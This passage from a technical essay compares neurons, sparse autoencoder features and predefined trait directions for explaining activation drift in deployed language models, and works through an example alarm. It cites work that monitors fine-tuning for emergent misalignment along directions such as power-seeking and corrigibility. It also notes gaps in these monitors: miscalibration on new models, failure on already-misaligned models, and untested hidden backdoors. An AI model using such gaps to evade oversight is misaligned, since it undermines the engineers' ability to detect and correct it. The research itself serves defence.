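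Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values as separate poles. In the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many responses that seemed unrelated were offshoots of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the percentages as preliminary, since they depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one job.

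The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. After an alarm, an engineer might have to make a harder distinction, such as between contracts and essays about contracts.

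*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the Gospels, so two very different kinds of traffic could set it off.

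Independent work also supports using neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far the sparsity extends, applying the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. The post does not test the 90% estimate, which concerns the neurons' meaning rather than their number, but it suggests that 20 named neurons will usually be a tiny part of what the model is doing.

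A neuron's description also depends on the text used to write it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one reason for studying models' internals was to explain novel behaviour in unexpected situations. Drift is one of those situations, and a description that engineers wrote from last year's traffic may be wrong for the new traffic that caused the alarm.

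I would not base a safety decision on the 90% figure, because it comes from the hypothesis's own proponent and has not been tested independently. Still, the evidence is good enough to prefer neurons to residual-stream coordinates for naming what moved. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions work best in those ranges. Clipping extreme values made sense for the residual stream, but here it would flatten the activations that engineers can interpret best. A count of how often each neuron fires strongly would be a better input to the chart.

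### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders are the main alternative for researchers who think neurons mix concepts. A common version computes a list of features **f** from the activation vector **x** and rebuilds the vector from them:

**f** = ReLU(**W**_e**x** + **b**_e), **x̂** = **W**_d**f** + **b**_d

Training the autoencoder minimises ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₁, so most features are zero on any one token. Each feature is active on few tokens but typically uses all the coordinates, unlike a sparse component, which uses only a few. An alarm on a feature therefore points to a concept but not to a short list of coordinates.

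Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that the method could extract interpretable features from a production model. If all 34 million were charted with an upper three-sigma limit, about 46,000 would exceed their limits by chance in every batch. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 0.001 would require limits of about 6.5 standard deviations. A feature that normally appears in 1% of conversations and rises to 1.5% moves by only five standard deviations in a batch of 10,000, so the chart would miss it. It makes more sense to chart a few components and consult the features after an alarm.

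Engineers can't use an autoencoder to name a change outside its dictionary. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but part of the activation vector will remain unexplained. Engineers can chart the squared reconstruction error, as they do with Q, to detect that something unnamed has changed. A new concept could also activate the nearest existing features and get a misleading name.

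### Directions chosen in advance

In a third approach, engineers first name the traits they care about, then find a direction in activation space for each. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, separate the activations of responses that show a trait, such as evil, from those of responses that don't. Engineers then measure how far fine-tuning shifts the model's activations along that direction.

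Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each with 30 questions. The direction is the difference between the two average activation vectors, rescaled to length 1:

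**d** = (**h̄**⁺ − **h̄**⁻)/‖**h̄**⁺ − **h̄**⁻‖

During fine-tuning, they repeatedly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and measured how the average moved along each of the seven directions. They then used a regression model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these movements. They fitted it on four training data sets and tested it on three others, where 217 of 468 checkpoints (saved versions of the models) gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The table compares several inputs to the regression.

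| Input | Regression method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Ridge (linear) | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Seven principal components | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| 256 autoencoder features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Size of the shift only | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |

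The named directions were not better in every comparison, although the first row is impressive. With a linear method, principal components missed about as many dangerous checkpoints as the traits did and gave far fewer false alarms. With nonlinear methods, the components missed 49–59% of the dangerous checkpoints. The autoencoder was much smaller than those of Templeton and colleagues. These components described shifts from earlier fine-tuning runs and were used with labelled examples, so the result doesn't show how well a chart fitted to ordinary traffic would work.

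The profile across traits helps distinguish dangerous training from harmless training. In a further test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned some models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and others on harmless answers to the same prompts. In Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, so a chart of distance alone could easily confuse the two. The seven-trait monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

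Fixed directions provide no name for a drift that nobody chose a direction for, such as a switch to Portuguese or a new habit of inventing citations. The seven names are also less precise than they look, because the directions overlap. Nghiem and colleagues advise reading the directions as a joint coordinate system, not as separate measures of each trait. For example, a rise in "power-seeking" may only accompany a fall in "harmlessness".

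The monitor also depended heavily on its calibration. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before the researchers refitted it to that model and 16.4% afterwards. It failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, and the researchers did not test it on deliberately hidden backdoors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds that neither persona vectors nor trait-space monitoring came with a null test, such as a comparison of two sets of readings from an unchanged model.

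### One alarm at three levels

Suppose a company runs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and charts how often the neurons in one layer fire strongly in each conversation. A sparse component with nonzero weights on 20 neurons, including one labeled "John", sets off an alarm.

The engineers need to know which neurons moved, including any outside the support. They collect 2,000 new conversations from after the alarm, because the ones that triggered it were selected for being extreme, and compare every neuron's average with the reference. By chance, about 39 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would be more than three standard errors from their means, but practically none would be more than five. Only the "John" neuron is more than five standard errors away. The engineers now know which coordinate moved, but not yet what it means.

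Shone and Dunlap report that the automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. The engineers read the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and propose the label "the name John is about to appear". To test the label, they use it to predict the neuron's activity in passages they haven't read, and check whether it predicts better than rival labels such as "hacking tools". They also switch the neuron off and see whether the model becomes less likely to write "John".

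The engineers should also apply their naming procedure to a few randomly chosen neurons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. If the engineers find equally convincing names for neurons regardless of the evidence, their method is too lenient.

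Even a correct name for the neuron doesn't identify the cause of the drift. Users may have started to study the Bible or to crack passwords, or somebody may have changed the model. The engineers replay their stored prompts and find no difference beyond rounding error, which suggests that the traffic changed. They then sort the conversations by customer and find that a firm that teaches computer security joined on Monday and accounts for 3% of them. Without the firm's conversations, the neuron's average returns to within one standard error of the reference. This is good evidence that those conversations caused the drift, and the engineers got it from customer records rather than from the neuron.

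If the replay had shown a difference, the engineers would have checked the release log and tried restoring the previous version. Comparing each neuron in the two versions could then have helped them work out what the update had taught the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. But if restoring the old version had removed the difference, the engineers could have kept that version in service before working out what the neuron represented.
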